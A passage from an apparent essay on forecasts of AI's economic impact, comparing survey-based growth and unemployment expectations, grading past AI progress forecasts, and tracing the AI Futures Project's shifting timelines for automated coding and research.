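*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in a later survey by the institute, from spring 2026, about four in five people in each group expected the world to look little different by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) points out that this question was not about GDP. The answer is compatible with quite fast growth. Four years of growth at 5 percent instead of 2 would make a country 12 percent richer than otherwise, but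 most of its streets would look the same.

Expectations for 2040 are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35 percent chance that it would matter more. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer. If 2030 looks familiar and AI rivals electricity by 2040, most of the change will come in the 2030s, after many economic forecasts end.

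### What people at AI companies expect

AI company leaders usually predict much larger effects. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. The economists in the institute's survey expect unemployment of about 6 percent even if progress is rapid.

Some of the most dramatic figures describe possible outcomes rather than expected ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. His figure matches the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP in that scenario at $44.44 trillion in January 2030, compared with $33.56 trillion without AI.

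Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, is more cautious. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese news report, he estimates that current models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over a decade.

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. Korinek and colleagues used the same adults' answers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The researchers ran each person's answers through Anthropic's economic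 model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the resulting growth rates, which appear below with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | US growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Median of every group in the institute's survey | 2.5% | 2030 |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | By 2050 |
| McCrory | 1.8 points more productivity growth a year | About a decade |
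| American adults' beliefs, run through the model | 5.4% | 2030 |
| Clark's $44 trillion | About 9% a year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Anthropic staff's beliefs, run through the model | 17.1% | 2030 |

The table includes two very different results for the American public. The institute asked people for a growth rate, and the median answer was 2.5 percent. Anthropic asked a different sample about AI and calculated a growth rate of 5.4 percent from their answers. People may not connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the economy, or they may allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

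### Disagreement about AI and about economics

Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* tested this on the experts' long-run forecasts and found the opposite. The method splits the variation in forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

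The first part, which would remain even if everyone knew how capable AI was going to be, turned out to be the larger one. Learning that rapid progress was certain would raise the economists' median growth forecast by only one percentage point, from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. But within the rapid scenario, their 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

News about AI progress alone therefore changes these forecasts very little. If the medians are treated as averages, the economists expect about 2.3 percent growth in the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Increasing the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would then raise their overall forecast only from 2.5 to 2.9 percent.

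Their 3.5 percent is hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms people at most tasks without costing more. Under the formula for movable workers, raising average growth from 2 to 3.5 percent for ten years requires AI to take over about 7 percent of today's work if the elasticity is 0.5, and 11 percent if it is 0.2. The economists must expect employers to leave most of AI's ability unused for many years, or something else to cancel much of the gain. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, but expecting so long a delay in office work seems too pessimistic.

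Cunningham's collection of 14 published forecasts supports both views. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, but both estimates assume that AI's abilities stay fixed, so the pace of progress can't explain the gap. However, the models that reach double-digit growth all assume that AI takes over most work, or at least automates its own research.

Anthropic's survey seems to support Cunningham. Staff and the public differ sharply about future capabilities, but in both groups people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings explain the largest part of the gap in implied growth between the two groups. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of the public say it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters.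 However, Anthropic put everyone's answers through the same economic model, so differences in the growth rates could not come from disagreement about how the economy works.

Forecasts of AI's abilities also differ more outside the institute's panels than within them. The institute's AI experts give an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The two groups would disagree about AI's economic importance in 2036 even if they shared every economic assumption.

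### Forecasts of AI progress and revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines his examples with two forecasts of time horizons.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
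|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI 2027, a 2025 scenario: largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | At least $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion by November |
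| AI experts, spring 2026: 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026: 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November |

Cotra, who now works at METR, has made similar mistakes. Her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, she expected a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is far closer to her original forecast. The comparison is loose because METR had switched to new and harder tasks, but she may have overreacted to one impressive model.

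Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 also looks too optimistic now, given OpenAI's stall. He thinks his earlier forecasts were too low because he assumed progress would partly return to its slower pre-2024 pace.

In Todd's account, company leaders' forecasts did fairly well. He suggests assuming that whatever they promise within six months will take six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher, marking four of its five settled forecasts as missed. It grades against exact deadlines and chooses high-profile predictions, so a low score is likely. The missed forecasts include Amodei's claim that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The only forecast marked as correct was of a gold-medal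 score at the mathematics Olympiad.

### Forecasts of jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI's effects on work have more often been too early than too late. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI now reads some medical images better than most radiologists, but hospitals still need radiologists, and the Ledger marks his forecast as missed.

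In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, the country has about 20 million more jobs. The estimate isn't clearly wrong, because it was about what computers could technically do and the two decades are not over. But the job growth does show that a high exposure figure is little help in predicting employment over the following ten years.

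Some economic forecasts did well. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $1 billion that year. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the essay's technical predictions mostly held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Economic growth depends on regulators, voters and managers as well as on technology, so a good record of forecasting AI capabilities is weak evidence of skill at forecasting GDP.

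Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over a decade. The time savings that American workers reported by mid-2026 would already imply a gain of about 1.1 percent. But the productivity data show only small effects so far, and his forecast could still prove right if the saved time does not lead to more output.

Most forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. But the same forecasters expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. Because economic effects lag behind capabilities, the forecasters' accuracy on GDP and employment so far supports a forecast of 2.5 percent growth less than it seems to.

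### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, recalled in August 2026 that his median for a milestone somewhat harder than the Automated Coder had once been 2030. By December 2025, he did not expect even the Automated Coder until early 2032. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier three times.

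| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came mostly from a shorter doubling time for METR's horizon. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

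In August the group stopped relying only on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now and needs to reach 20, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. With the 3.6-month doubling time implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. The staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would make the trend too fast only if their bias has been growing.

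The group added revenue as a third method, although it had seen "something silly" in extrapolating revenue the previous December. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. He chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The November revision was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the group's most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, that had less than a 4 percent chance of happening. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a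 company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

This revision depends heavily on one assessment. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and call their explanation of the model's failure highly preliminary. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

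In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario, AI 2027. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but much closer to it than most people expected when it appeared.

The dates keep moving, but for an economic forecast to 2036 it matters more that they all fall before 2033. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years of fully automated software research. On that timing, automation in 2027 would bring explosive growth by 2033, well before the forecast period ends, while automation in 2032 could bring it as late as 2038, after the period ends.

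### Three uncertain inputs

Moderate disagreements about each step can add up to an enormous disagreement about the total. The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates, but informed people could defend each range for 2036.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do or help with | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Share of those tasks for which firms use it | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
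| Cost saving on each use | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Rise in output (the product) | 0.5% | 24% | 53 |

The full range overstates the uncertainty if the three inputs are unrelated, because they are unlikely to all be at the bottom or all at the top. If each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, and errors are independent and equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, the 80 percent interval for the product is about 1 to 11 percent, with a midpoint of 3.3 percent.

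The inputs probably rise and fall together, because better AI can do more tasks and saves more on each, which gives firms more reason to adopt it. The true interval is therefore wider than 1 to 11 percent and closer to the full range.

If the inputs are independent, knowing the share of tasks exactly would narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 7 percent, while knowing adoption exactly would narrow it only to about 1.1 to 10 percent. On these numbers, learning what AI can do would help most, contrary to what the institute found among its experts. But the result depends on the ranges, and for someone confident about AI's abilities but unsure about adoption, learning about adoption would help more.

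Even 24 percent over ten years is only about 2.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. This calculation can't produce the growth rates that Clark or Anthropic's staff have in mind, partly because it omits the extra investment that follows higher productivity, new goods, and faster research. It is also only a first approximation. For savings this large, the formula for big changes, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives 35 percent instead of 24.

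Correcting other omissions would lower the total. The calculation assumes that displaced workers find equally valuable work, and it doesn't subtract the cost of running AI unless the savings figure already does. It also leaves out the possibility of a crash. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expect growth to continue, and most often date the start of the next recession to 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause will be a collapse in AI spending. Such a recession could lower output for several years of the forecast even if AI's abilities were unaffected.
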